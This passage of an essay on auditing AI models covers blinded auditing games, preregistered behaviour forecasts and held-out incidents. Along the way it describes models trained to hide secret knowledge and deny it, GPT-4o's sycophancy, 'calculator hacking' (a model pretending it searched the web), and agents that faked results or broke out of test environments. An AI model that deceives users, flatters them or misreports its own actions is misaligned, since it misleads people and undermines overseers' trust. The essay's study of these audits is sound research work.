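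Sheshadri and colleagues hid the identity of their targets as well as the planted behaviour. Each target was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", an invented model from an invented company. They repeated that identity in the system prompt during the audit, so asking a target its name would not help an auditor identify it.

But every target had a planted behaviour, so the auditor could never raise a false alarm. The researchers also point out that Llama had quirks before they trained it. An auditor could correctly report one of these and still lose the game, because the grader gave credit only for the planted behaviour.

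Auditors sometimes know much more about what they are looking for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions written in a code called Base64, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. In each case, the researchers told the auditor, a smaller language model, what kind of secret to look for. The auditor had one guess at the word and five at the coded instruction, and it chose between male and female for the gender.

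With the best techniques, which involved writing the start of a reply, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender. However, guessing alone would get the gender right half the time, and an auditor who first had to discover that the model was hiding something about gender would face a much harder task. The researchers gave the hints because their auditor had only one exchange to work from.

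The researchers also blinded the auditor by choosing a model that couldn't decode the Base64, because a more capable one could have. They repeated some of the tests with activations from the original model, before it had learned any secret. In those tests, the tools' output didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except with the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly read. This is good evidence that the tools had picked up the secret, and that the auditor wasn't just reading meaning into whatever words the tools produced.

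### Twelve incidents and a coin

An audit of real incidents can combine these methods. Suppose a preparer finds 12 public incidents for which the developers still have both the affected version of the model and a matched control version without the behaviour. For each incident, the preparer tosses a coin to decide which version the auditor gets. The auditor examines it with a fixed budget and says whether it is the affected version or the control.

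An auditor who has read everything about the GPT-4o incident still doesn't know how the coin tosses landed. Calling every model "affected" would be right six times out of 12 on average. Of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of tosses, a guesser gets exactly 10 right in 66, 11 right in 12 and all 12 right in one, so the chance of guessing 10 or more correctly is 79/4,096, or about 1.9%.

However, the test is small, so a good auditor can easily fail it. An auditor who identifies the right version 80% of the time will get at least 10 answers right in only 56% of attempts. At 90% accuracy, that rises to 89%. A score of eight or nine would therefore be weak evidence that the method doesn't work.

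The preparer should toss the coin separately each time, even if this yields eight affected versions and four controls. If the split were fixed at six and six, an auditor who knew this could work out some answers by elimination. An auditor who guessed by picking six of the 12 at random as "affected" would also have a 4.0% chance of getting at least 10 right, about twice the chance of doing so by guessing under separate tosses.

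Finding good controls is harder. OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o also contained more recent data, so an auditor might identify it by asking about recent news and never notice the flattery. To reduce this problem, the grader should give credit for a correct answer only if the auditor also describes a relevant difference in behaviour. The previous version is a doubtful control because the New York Times reported that it was sycophantic too. The preparer therefore needs to measure the behaviour in both versions before the audit starts, and drop the incident if they are too similar.

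With an open model, researchers can make a closer match by retraining it without the data that caused the problem, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2. The control should go through the same amount of training as the affected version, because training can leave traces unrelated to the fault. In an early draft of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models almost entirely on examples involving the secret. This left patterns in the activations that made the tools unrealistically effective on the models with a secret word. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

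### Revealing the answer in stages

The coin toss shows whether an auditor can tell a faulty model from a healthy one, but not how much help the auditor needed. To measure that, the preparer can reveal, one at a time, the four things an auditor may know and collect a written answer after each.

In this invented example, the preparer first tells the auditor only that some version of each target was involved in an incident, and that a coin flip decided which version to supply. The preparer then reveals the model's name, a description of the behaviour and the published cause, one at a time. After every stage, the auditor says whether the target is affected or healthy, what behaviour it shows and what might have caused it. The preparer doesn't say whether any answer was right until the end.

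| What the auditor knows | Correct versions, out of 12 | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| An incident occurred | 6 | 61% |
| Also the model | 7 | 39% |
| Also the behaviour | 11 | 0.3% |
| Also the cause | 11 | 0.3% |

This auditor can confirm a fault that someone else has described but can't find it on its own. The method might be useful to a developer with a list of user complaints, but it would have been much less useful to OpenAI's testers in April 2025, who did not know what to look for.

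If the score had jumped as soon as the auditor learned the models' names, before the preparer had described any behaviour, the most likely reason would be that the names reminded the auditor of the news stories.

In this design, some of the improvement may come from practice, because the auditor has spent more time with the models by the last stage. Researchers can measure this effect with a second group of auditors who get the same time but no further information. The stages also give the auditor four attempts to reach 10 correct answers, so the chance of passing by luck could be as high as 7.7% instead of 1.9%. Researchers avoid this by choosing beforehand which stage counts as the main test.

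### Checking whether the blind held

People in clinical trials often work out which treatment they are getting. Webster and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin C for colds in which the vitamin pills tasted sour and the placebos tasted sweet. Vitamin C appeared to help, but the researchers found no benefit among participants who had not guessed their treatment.

At the end of an audit, the preparer should ask the auditor to name the public incident behind each target, or to say "don't know". Suppose the auditor got 10 of the 12 versions right and recognised seven of the incidents. If the auditor was right about all seven of those, they got only three of the other five right. Someone guessing would get at least three of five right half the time, so the auditor passed almost entirely because of the incidents they recognised.

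An auditor who recognises the incident may have found strong evidence of flattery first and only then realised where it came from, so recognition doesn't prove that the auditor relied on memory. Drug trials have the same difficulty, because patients who suddenly feel much better conclude that they got the real drug. The statistician Stephen Senn called this "unblinding through efficacy" and argued that a successful trial should produce it.

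Guesses can also reflect expectations. In a trial of two drugs to prevent strokes, clinicians expected one called sulfinpyrazone to work better than aspirin, so they tended to assume that patients who were doing well had received it. Aspirin turned out to be more effective. David Sackett, a pioneer of evidence-based medicine, used this example to argue against testing whether blinding worked. Webster and colleagues disagree and recommend asking people what they believe and why, so that readers can tell whether a guess was based on a drug's sour taste or a patient's dramatic recovery.

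The coin toss helps distinguish these explanations. If auditors name the GPT-4o incident just as often with the control version, something other than the fault revealed which model it was, such as its writing style or the preparer's instructions. If they name it only with the affected version, they probably recognised it from the behaviour.

Asking a human auditor early on which incident a target came from may prompt them to start thinking about famous incidents. With a model auditor, researchers can avoid this by showing the audit's opening messages to a separate copy of the model and asking that copy instead.

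To check whether the grader was blinded, researchers can use an index that Heejung Bang and colleagues developed for drug trials. They ask the grader whether each finding came from an auditor with the tool or without it, and allow "don't know" as an answer. For each group, they subtract the number of wrong guesses from the number of right ones and divide by the total number of findings. Random guessing would give an index of 0, and a grader who always guessed right would give 1. Suppose that for 40 findings made with the tool, the grader guesses right 22 times, guesses wrong 10 times and answers "don't know" 8 times. The index is then (22 − 10)/40 = 0.30.

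They also have to calculate the score for the other group. A grader who also guesses "tool" for 22 of 40 findings made without it, and "no tool" for 10, scores −0.30 there. That grader tends to guess "tool" and can't tell the two groups apart. Few clinical trials publish such checks. Webster and colleagues give estimates of the share that do, ranging from 2% to 24%.

### When the auditor recognises the model

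Blinding may fail because a famous chatbot is hard to disguise. Many people would recognise GPT-4o's phrasing and layout after a few replies, whatever name the system prompt gives it. An experienced auditor may identify the model within minutes and remember what happened with the April update.

Researchers can hide some of this by having a helper model rewrite every reply in plain prose before the auditor sees it. This would work reasonably well for invented citations, which would survive the rewriting. It would work badly for GPT-4o, because removing the model's gushing tone could also remove the sycophancy. The preparer can test whether rewriting removes the fault by measuring the behaviour before and after.

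If the disguise fails, the auditor still doesn't know which version the coin flip selected. An auditor who recognises GPT-4o will know to test for flattery, but still has to run the test and interpret the result correctly. One who answers from memory will report flattery in the control version about as often as in the affected one. The audit then tests whether the auditor can detect a known fault, which is useful as long as the report doesn't present it as discovery. The grader can also stay blind to the tool and the version, however much the auditor knows.

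If researchers have access to only one incident, they can give 12 fresh copies of a model auditor the same pair of GPT-4o versions, with a separate coin toss for each copy. The 1.9% figure still applies because each copy has to identify its own version. But all 12 copies learned the same news in training and are looking for the same fault, so a high score would show that this auditor can detect GPT-4o's sycophancy, but not how well it would do with other incidents.

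Partial blinding fails when something unrelated to the fault distinguishes the two versions, as fresher data might with GPT-4o. It also fails for questions about the cause once the auditor recognises the incident. An auditor who has read OpenAI's explanation and sees a chatbot mention goblins in every other metaphor already knows the only published cause, the "Nerdy" personality, and the coin doesn't hide it. The preparer can still count the auditor's answer about the version, but should exclude any answer about the cause given after the auditor recognised the incident.

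## What does preregistering an audit fix, and what does it leave open?

A team that can't blind itself to the answer can still commit to a method in advance. In preregistration, researchers post a dated public record of their hypotheses, measurements and scoring rules before they see any outcomes. If the audit goes badly, anyone can compare the report with the plan and see whether the team switched to a more lenient scoring rule.

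Preregistration protects an audit only from what the team learns after writing the plan. A team that preregisters an audit of GPT-4o today may already know about the thumbs-up signal, which people have been able to read about since May 2025.

### What the plan has to settle

A useful plan settles in advance every choice that could affect the result. The entries in this table are invented examples for an audit of GPT-4o that uses a tool for reading activations.

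| Choice | Entry in the plan | What the team could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The April and March versions, by exact identifier | Report on whichever version flatters more |
| Prompts | All 200 prompts, or the rule for generating them | Drop the prompts that revealed nothing |
| Tool | One layer, with fixed filter settings | Try layers until one shows "excessive praise" |
| Budget | 20 runs per version, 25,000 tokens each, no reruns | Keep going until a run succeeds |
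| Guesses | One cause per run | Submit ten and report the best |
| Grading | The grader, its instructions, and examples of a match and a near miss | Decide afterwards that a vague finding counts |
| Failure | An uplift of less than 10 points over chatting alone | Describe a disappointing result as a pilot |

The plan also needs rules for accidents, such as what the team will do if someone finds a bug in the grader after the results are in. It should state what each team member already knew. On the standard form on the Open Science Framework, a website where many researchers register their plans, researchers state whether the data already exist and whether anyone has looked at them. An audit plan can include the same information about the published explanation.

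A team that followed this plan could not switch to a layer that gave better results or leave out a failed attempt. But it would still have written the 200 prompts knowing that GPT-4o flattered people. If half of the prompts present bad business plans, the audit will find flattery as registered, and the registration will make the result look more rigorous than it is.

Preregistration therefore works best on questions whose answer the team doesn't know. The cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy is a poor candidate. Better candidates are whether a tool helps blinded auditors and whether an auditor assigned a version by coin flip can tell if it is the affected one. A forecast of how a model will behave after release is better still. OpenAI has registered such a forecast, and the record shows in unusual detail what a registration can and can't do.

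### Replaying old conversations through a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. The team takes real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. When the team replayed GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.4, about 25 in every 100,000 replies counted as hateful, and the team used that rate as its forecast for hate.

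After the release, the same graders check the new model's real traffic. For GPT-5.4, the team used about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026 and tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

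The team registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every category would stay at GPT-5.2's rate.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts from Challenging Prompts, a set of conversations that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used for release decisions. This comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content.
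- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's traffic.

The team scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. If the forecast rate is *p* and the graders find *K* cases among *N* replies, the score is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*, and lower is better. A forecast scores much worse if it gives a very low rate for something that turns out to be fairly common. The team took the difference between the two forecasts' scores in each category and averaged it across categories.

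They then calculated how likely chance was to produce such an average. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one. Nine categories give 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of directions, and the p-value is the share of these combinations whose average favours the simulation at least as strongly as the real average did.

In their hypothesis about new behaviours, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times in that many conversations, and almost certainly at least 10. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic, as they had predicted, but it would also have found nothing new if it had missed behaviours that were there.

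### Two forecasts and a correction

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which the paper says was before the release. But Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 was already rolling out on 5 March, and the study's measurement window, which was to open seven days after release, began on 12 March, which also implies a 5 March release. The difference may be because the rollout was gradual, as 9to5Mac (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying. One day matters little, because nobody could have measured such rare behaviours that quickly, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, already contained forecasts from a pilot of the method.

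After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. It kept the same categories, measurement window, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests. The team says none of its members looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The revised forecasts were therefore outcome-blinded, but they weren't made before the events they forecast, because the outcomes had existed since 26 March.

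After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes that had both made the simulation look better than it was. One was an error in the code that turned Challenging Prompts results into forecasts. The other was a copying error in the registration, which gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The paper reports the results at every stage.

| Stage | Categories won against Challenging Prompts | p | Categories won against "no change" | p |
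|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 7 of 9 | 0.135 | 11 of 20 | 0.642 |
| Blinded revision, 20 April | 8 of 9 | 0.006 | 12 of 20 | 0.199 |
| After corrections | 6 of 9 | 0.047 | 11 of 20 | 0.657 |

Chance would match the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts in 69 of the 512 assignments at first, then in 3, and finally in 24. The final count gives a p-value of about 0.047, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues write that it should not count as confirmatory. A p-value is valid only if the outcome couldn't have influenced the calculation, and someone who has seen the results can choose which numbers to recheck and when to stop. These corrections hurt the team's own method, so there is little reason to suspect them, but nobody can say what the team would have rechecked if the April result had been disappointing.

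Almost all of the remaining advantage comes from three of the nine categories: sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism.

The simulation never convincingly beat the assumption that nothing would change. Across the 20 categories, it had a small average advantage in April and a small disadvantage in the final analysis. A calculation from the published rates shows that correcting the copying error, a single wrong entry in a spreadsheet, accounts for the whole change. Because the registration was public, the team could not have fixed the entry silently.

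Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where behaviour changed a lot. Its forecast was closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This comparison isn't among the registered hypotheses, and it favours the simulation in the first group, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong there by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer also can't use the distinction before a release, because it doesn't yet know which categories will change a lot.

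### How far to trust the blinding

The website's date stamp proves when the team filed its forecasts, but not what the team had already seen. By 20 April, people had been using GPT-5.4 for more than six weeks. A team member could have read complaints about it, or heard about its behaviour from colleagues, without opening the study's data.

The forecasts suggest that the team hadn't seen the real rates before making them. In the March system card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The April forecast was 36.5, and the real rate was 63.4. If both forecasts measured harassment in the same way, the revision made this one less accurate. The April forecast for another behaviour was wrong by a factor of 21, and a team that had seen the real rate would probably have come closer.

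Popular accounts of the study leave out some of this history. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says that the researchers locked in their GPT-5.4 forecasts before they could look at real usage data. This matches the team's report, but the article doesn't mention that these forecasts replaced earlier ones after the release. Judging a registration requires checking its revisions as well as its date.

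### Calculator hacking, in hindsight and in advance

The forecast that missed by a factor of 21 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. In the study's best-known claim about finding new problems, Williams and colleagues say that an automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment "would have surfaced" the behaviour before release.

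That claim is retrospective. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, makes it in those words in one place, consistent with the paper, but elsewhere overstates the result by saying that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release".

The difference matters because the simulation first had to produce the behaviour, and an auditor then had to notice it among many ordinary replies and recognise it as a problem. There is good evidence for the first step. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that ends in 2024, and GPT-5.1 hacked the calculator about as often as it did in real use. So the behaviour appears even when the prompts are older than the model. But they counted it with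 a grader that already had a category called "calculator hacking". Testing the second step would require an auditor with no prior knowledge of the behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, the team had to commit to a number. Its blinded forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, down from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the observed rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 21, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

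The pilot forecasts in the March system card also covered calculator hacking. OpenAI took the forecasts as a sign that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". OpenAI gave most weight to its most concerning categories, and calculator hacking is a fairly mild fault that affected about one reply in 2,800. Still, the simulation results for it were reassuring, and the behaviour then got much worse.

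Williams and colleagues acknowledge that "errors of this size limit the reliance one can place on our pipeline", at least in its current form. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the prompts both matched, any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment, which accounted for most of the error for calculator hacking. They suspect that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product, and report that they have since fixed this. With a perfect environment, their largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The diagnosis is plausible, especially for a behaviour that depends on a browser tool, but they made it after seeing the error, so only a new forecast can test it.

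The bad forecast also weakens the retrospective claim. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4 and the team had simulated 200,000 replies before release, the behaviour would have turned up three or four times at the simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000, compared with about 70 times at the real rate. Auditors who needed ten examples to notice something new would have missed it more than 99% of the time. They might need fewer than ten, and the simulation may reproduce GPT-5.1's behaviour much better than GPT-5.4's. But if the method can catch a fault in one model and nearly miss the same fault two versions later, we can infer little from one success in hindsight about how often it would succeed. The authors call that success limited evidence because it involves a single, relatively common behaviour.

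### Did knowing the outcomes help?

The study includes a rough test of whether hindsight inflated its results. The team ran the same simulation for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after their real rates were known, and for GPT-5.4 without looking at its real rates. If knowing the outcomes had helped, the retrospective forecasts should have been more accurate than the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

For nine categories of disallowed content, the paper lists whether the simulation correctly predicted if a behaviour would become more or less common.

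| Release | Knowledge of outcomes | Direction right, all categories | Direction right, changes of at least 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Retrospective | 7 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Retrospective | 6 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Blinded | 7 of 9 | 4 of 4 |

The retrospective forecasts were right in 13 of 18 cases (72%) and the blinded ones in 7 of 9 (78%), which gives no sign that hindsight inflated the retrospective accuracy.

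One likely reason is that this kind of study leaves little room for hindsight to affect the result. A computer samples the conversations at random, the model writes its replies, and a grader with fixed instructions counts the violations. Nobody chooses a promising prompt or decides whether a vague finding is close enough to count. The team could still have tuned the simulation on the older releases, whose outcomes it knew, but it could not easily have pushed one category up and another down. The auditor of GPT-4o who picks out the label "encouragement" has much more freedom. The lack of inflation in a study that counts violations is therefore only weak evidence that audits that depend on interpretation are free of it.

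Nine categories are also too few to support a firm conclusion. Coin tosses would get at least seven of the nine right about 9% of the time. A method whose true accuracy had dropped from 72% in hindsight to 60% when blinded would still get seven or more right about 23% of the time. These figures assume the categories are independent, which they probably aren't, because a change that makes a model more permissive can raise several kinds of violation at once. The table also omits deception, so it leaves out calculator hacking.

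The study's most quoted result comes from the last column, where the simulation gets the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 54% for Challenging Prompts. The team's forum summary, also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents this as a finding of "our GPT-5.4 study", but only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded release, and the other nine are retrospective.

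The 54% also slightly understates the accuracy of Challenging Prompts. Three of its six misses concern extremism, where no model had given an unsafe reply to the test prompts, so the method predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Without those cases, Challenging Prompts was right in 7 of 10 and the simulation in 9 of 10.

### What happened when other sciences tried this

Psychologists have used preregistration for longer, and their experience suggests that a public plan helps less than one might hope unless someone enforces it. In the strictest form, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone collects the data, so the authors don't need the results they hoped for to get published.

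In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The choice of topic may explain some of that gap, since more than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps ones the authors doubted. But even among the registered reports that tested something new, only half supported their first hypothesis. It is hard to believe that psychologists are right 96% of the time, so many failures must go unpublished or be reworked into successes.

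Preregistration seems to do less when no journal has promised to publish the results. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones without preregistration. The preregistered studies tended to have larger samples, but they reported positive results just as often. Researchers could still decide what to submit, and journals could still prefer positive results. This suggests that an audit team should arrange publication before it runs anything.

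Researchers also depart from their plans, often without mentioning it. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 early preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* against their registrations. Only two followed the plan completely. Of the others, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. The departures mostly concerned sample sizes, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis.

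Departing from a plan can be the right decision. OpenAI's team would not have helped readers by keeping a baseline it knew was miscopied. Its record is good by the standard of those 27 studies, since it reported the revision and both errors and showed how each stage affected the results. Readers of an audit should check for the same things, which requires reading the registration itself, because "preregistered" in an abstract means only that a plan exists.

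### Forecasts that somebody else sets

OpenAI chose what to forecast, made the forecasts and scored them. Two years earlier, Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* had proposed dividing those jobs. In Chan's "prediction evaluation", a regulator would build a new set of tests for a developer's model and describe them in detail. The developer, working in a monitored setting where it could not run the tests, would predict whether the model would succeed at each one. The regulator would then run the tests and compare the results with the predictions.

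The proposal restricts what the developer knows as well as later choices. The administrator can describe the tests only in outline, or limit the developer's time and computing power. Chan also suggests comparing the developer's accuracy with that of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size. If the developer does no better than this group, its detailed knowledge of the model isn't helping it predict what the model will do.

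An auditor with an explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy could take the same test. Someone else would write 50 new prompts, and the auditor would predict which of them the April version would answer with more flattery than the March version. OpenAI's post doesn't contain those results. A control group that had read the post but had not used the model would show how many of the results an informed outsider could guess.

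Chan sees several problems. It might be simpler to run more tests and skip the predictions. Everyone might be about equally bad at predicting, and then the scores would reveal little about any particular developer. And if a regulator punished developers more for underestimating a danger than for overestimating it, developers would learn to exaggerate the danger.

A more mundane problem is that measuring tools can change before a forecast is checked. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it explained in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not check them fairly because the simulation had since changed so much that the forecasts and the real rates were no longer comparable. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future. A team that improves its measuring tools after every forecast can unintentionally prevent its forecasts from ever being scored. It could avoid this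 by keeping a frozen copy of the old graders and running them once more on the new traffic, whatever the improved version shows.

In the same card, OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, will produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, with no other significant changes. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories at once. If ten independent categories were tested and none had changed, that procedure would still flag at least one change about 65% of the time. The forecasts are specific enough for OpenAI to test by running July's graders on Sol's real conversations.

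## Which incidents and model versions can still give an unspoiled test?

When OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-5.6, nobody could look up the answers, because users had not yet had the conversations. Auditors can come close to this by using a held-out incident, which was not used to develop the method and whose explanation they haven't seen. Researchers can audit a new incident before anyone explains it, ask a developer to withhold the cause, or look for incidents too obscure for the auditors to have read about. They can also test an older checkpoint of a famous model, though this helps less than it seems to.

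| Source of the test | Who must cooperate | How the answer can leak |
|---|---|---|
| New incident | The developer, once it has withdrawn the version | Users' complaints, news coverage, employees' posts |
| Sealed explanation | The developer, and an outsider who holds the document | Employees' remarks, or the way the developer describes the case |
| Obscure incident | A preparer, and whoever established the cause | Reading by human auditors, or a model auditor's training data |
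| Older checkpoint | The developer, unless the weights are public | The auditor already knows which version and behaviour matter |

### Auditing an incident before anyone has explained it

In the GPT-4o incident, outsiders could examine the unaltered April version for only two or three days before OpenAI changed its system prompt. The company was already withdrawing the model when it published its first, short explanation late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI also admitted that it had expected the change to be subtle and so had not announced the update. Few people therefore knew there was a new version to examine.

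An auditor who reaches a finding before the developer explains the incident can file it on a public registry that date-stamps each document. To avoid tipping off other auditors, they can publish only a hash, a short code computed from the document. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but anyone who later receives the document can check that it produces the same one. The filing should contain the exact model version, every prompt and reply, and one stated cause with a probability attached. If the developer later publishes an explanation, a grader compares it with the filed cause.

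A publication date can prove that a finding came before the developer's explanation, but the auditor may have learned part of the answer elsewhere. On 30 April, Thacker (2025) published *Introducing the Glazing Score*, a test of whether models validate obviously irrational beliefs. He could not have read OpenAI's detailed account of 2 May, but he built the test in response to "the recent drama" about ChatGPT telling people that they were prophets or gods, so he already knew about the behaviour. By 1 May, Fortune (2025) was quoting experts on the dangers of a chatbot that agrees with everyone, and human auditors who had heard nothing about flattery were becoming hard to find.

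Early explanations can also mislead an auditor. Willison (2025) first suspected the "vibe" instruction, but after reading OpenAI's detailed second account, he described the system prompt change as a temporary fix. He had published and dated his first explanation, so readers can see that it came before that account and that he later revised it. Most early guesses leave no such record, and if people remember only the ones that turned out right, early auditors will look much better than they were.

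To prevent this, a team should decide in advance which incidents it will audit, such as every update that any of three named developers withdraws within a month of release. It should then file a finding for each one and report how many were wrong. It should also report how many it could not score, since a developer may never explain why it withdrew a model.

Auditors could start even earlier with the developer's help. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before its release. An auditor in such a trial would be in much the same position as OpenAI's own testers in April 2025 and could file findings before any incident occurred. Most of these filings would concern models that turned out fine, so they would also show how often the auditor raises false alarms.

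### Asking the developer to keep the cause sealed

A developer often knows the cause of a fault before anyone else. It could deposit its explanation with an outside organisation, give auditors access to the model, and publish the explanation only after the auditors have filed their findings. The deposit is needed because a developer that kept the document itself could change it to agree with a good finding or to avoid an embarrassing one.

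The main objection is that people need explanations quickly. Users want to know whether their conversations were affected, and other developers may be about to make the same mistake. OpenAI published its detailed account a week after completing the rollout, and a longer silence would have been hard to defend. A developer could reduce the harm by announcing the behaviour and its fix at once and sealing only the cause, perhaps for two weeks. The auditors would then know the incident, the version and the behaviour, so the test would only show whether they could find the cause. If the developer caught a fault before release, nobody outside is waiting for an explanation, so it could seal everything.

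The sealed explanation also has to be good enough to serve as an answer key. If OpenAI had sealed its first account of the GPT-4o incident, the answer key would have been out of date three days later. Developers should therefore deposit their evidence along with their conclusion, especially any experiment in which they removed the suspected cause and retrained the model. They should also say how confident they are. If a developer considered its explanation only 60% likely, whether an auditor names the same cause does not clearly show whether the audit succeeded.

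A developer could still make the test too easy. It may prefer to share faults that its own tools found easily, because it will probably have the firmest explanations for those. An outside organisation can limit this by asking for every fault in some period and choosing from them at random. Employees may also discuss a fault publicly, as they did in the first days after the GPT-4o update.

Agreement between two investigations is stronger evidence when neither team has seen the other's findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they state that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but that their investigation partly informed it.

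### Looking for incidents the auditors have not read about

Most AI model failures never become famous. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Few people could describe more than a handful of them. A preparer could choose some of these cases, obtain the models involved and give them to auditors under neutral names.

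Researchers still need to check what the auditors recognise or remember. Even a rarely discussed incident may be in a model auditor's training data, because the preparer usually knows about it from a written account. For example, the public did not know about calculator hacking until OpenAI's researchers described it, and models trained after that may know both the behaviour and its name.

The causes of obscure incidents tend to be less certain than those of famous ones because fewer people have investigated them. The accepted cause may rest on one engineer's opinion, or there may be no accepted cause. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would help to establish causes, but this again depends on the developers. Without such access, a preparer can use many obscure incidents to test whether auditors find the behaviour, but only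 a few to test whether they find the cause.

The preparer may also know of an incident only because some method was good at finding it. If METR's staff found a case by searching transcripts for signs of cheating, a tool that searches transcripts has an advantage on that case over one that reads activations. The preparer should record how each incident was first found and avoid testing a tool mainly on cases that similar tools discovered.

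### Why an incident can serve only once

Suppose a team tries its new tool on GPT-4o and the tool misses the thumbs-up signal. The team changes a filter and tries again, and after six more changes the tool points to user feedback. The team used the known answer each time it decided whether to keep changing the settings, even though nobody typed it into the tool, so the tool was almost bound to succeed eventually. This team can no longer use the incident as an unspoiled test, because another success on it cannot show how the tool would do on a problem the team hasn't seen.

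A team that tunes its method on all of its incidents can overestimate how well the method works, even if it uses several incidents. Suppose every version of a method finds the right cause half the time, and the team tries eight versions on the same five incidents and keeps the best. Each version has a 19% chance of getting at least four of the five right, so the chance that at least one version does so is 1 − 0.8125⁸ = 81%. The team will probably report a success rate of 80% or more, but the version it chose will succeed only about half the time on new incidents. With 20 incidents, the chance that at least one of the eight versions gets 16 or more right is only about 5%. These figures assume that the versions' results are independent. Similar versions tend to succeed and fail on the same incidents, which makes it less likely that one of them will reach a high score by luck.

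The usual remedy in machine learning is to divide the cases before starting. A team might develop its method on famous incidents, such as the one involving GPT-4o, because the researchers know them too well to use them for testing, and keep obscure incidents for a single final test. If the team changes the method because the final test went badly, it can't reuse those incidents to test the new version and needs to find others.

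Another team that hasn't seen the answers can still use the same incidents, as long as the first team keeps them confidential. Publication ends that confidentiality, because a paper that reports success on ten held-out incidents has to describe at least some of them for readers to judge the result. Future auditors, both human and model, will read those descriptions. An outside organisation could instead keep the incidents permanently, run each team's method on them and return only a total score, but readers would then have to trust that organisation about the quality of the cases.

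An incident also stops being an unspoiled test once the developer writes tests for it. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o failure by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* objects that this leaves the company exposed to any failure it has no test for. It is useful to know that a later model passes the sycophancy tests, but the company wrote them after it knew what to look for, so a pass is weak evidence that the improved process would have caught the goblins.

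### How much a few incidents can show

Held-out incidents are scarce, so tests that use them will tend to be small. A blind auditor who finds the right cause in four of five incidents has an observed success rate of 80%, but a much worse method could easily do as well by luck.

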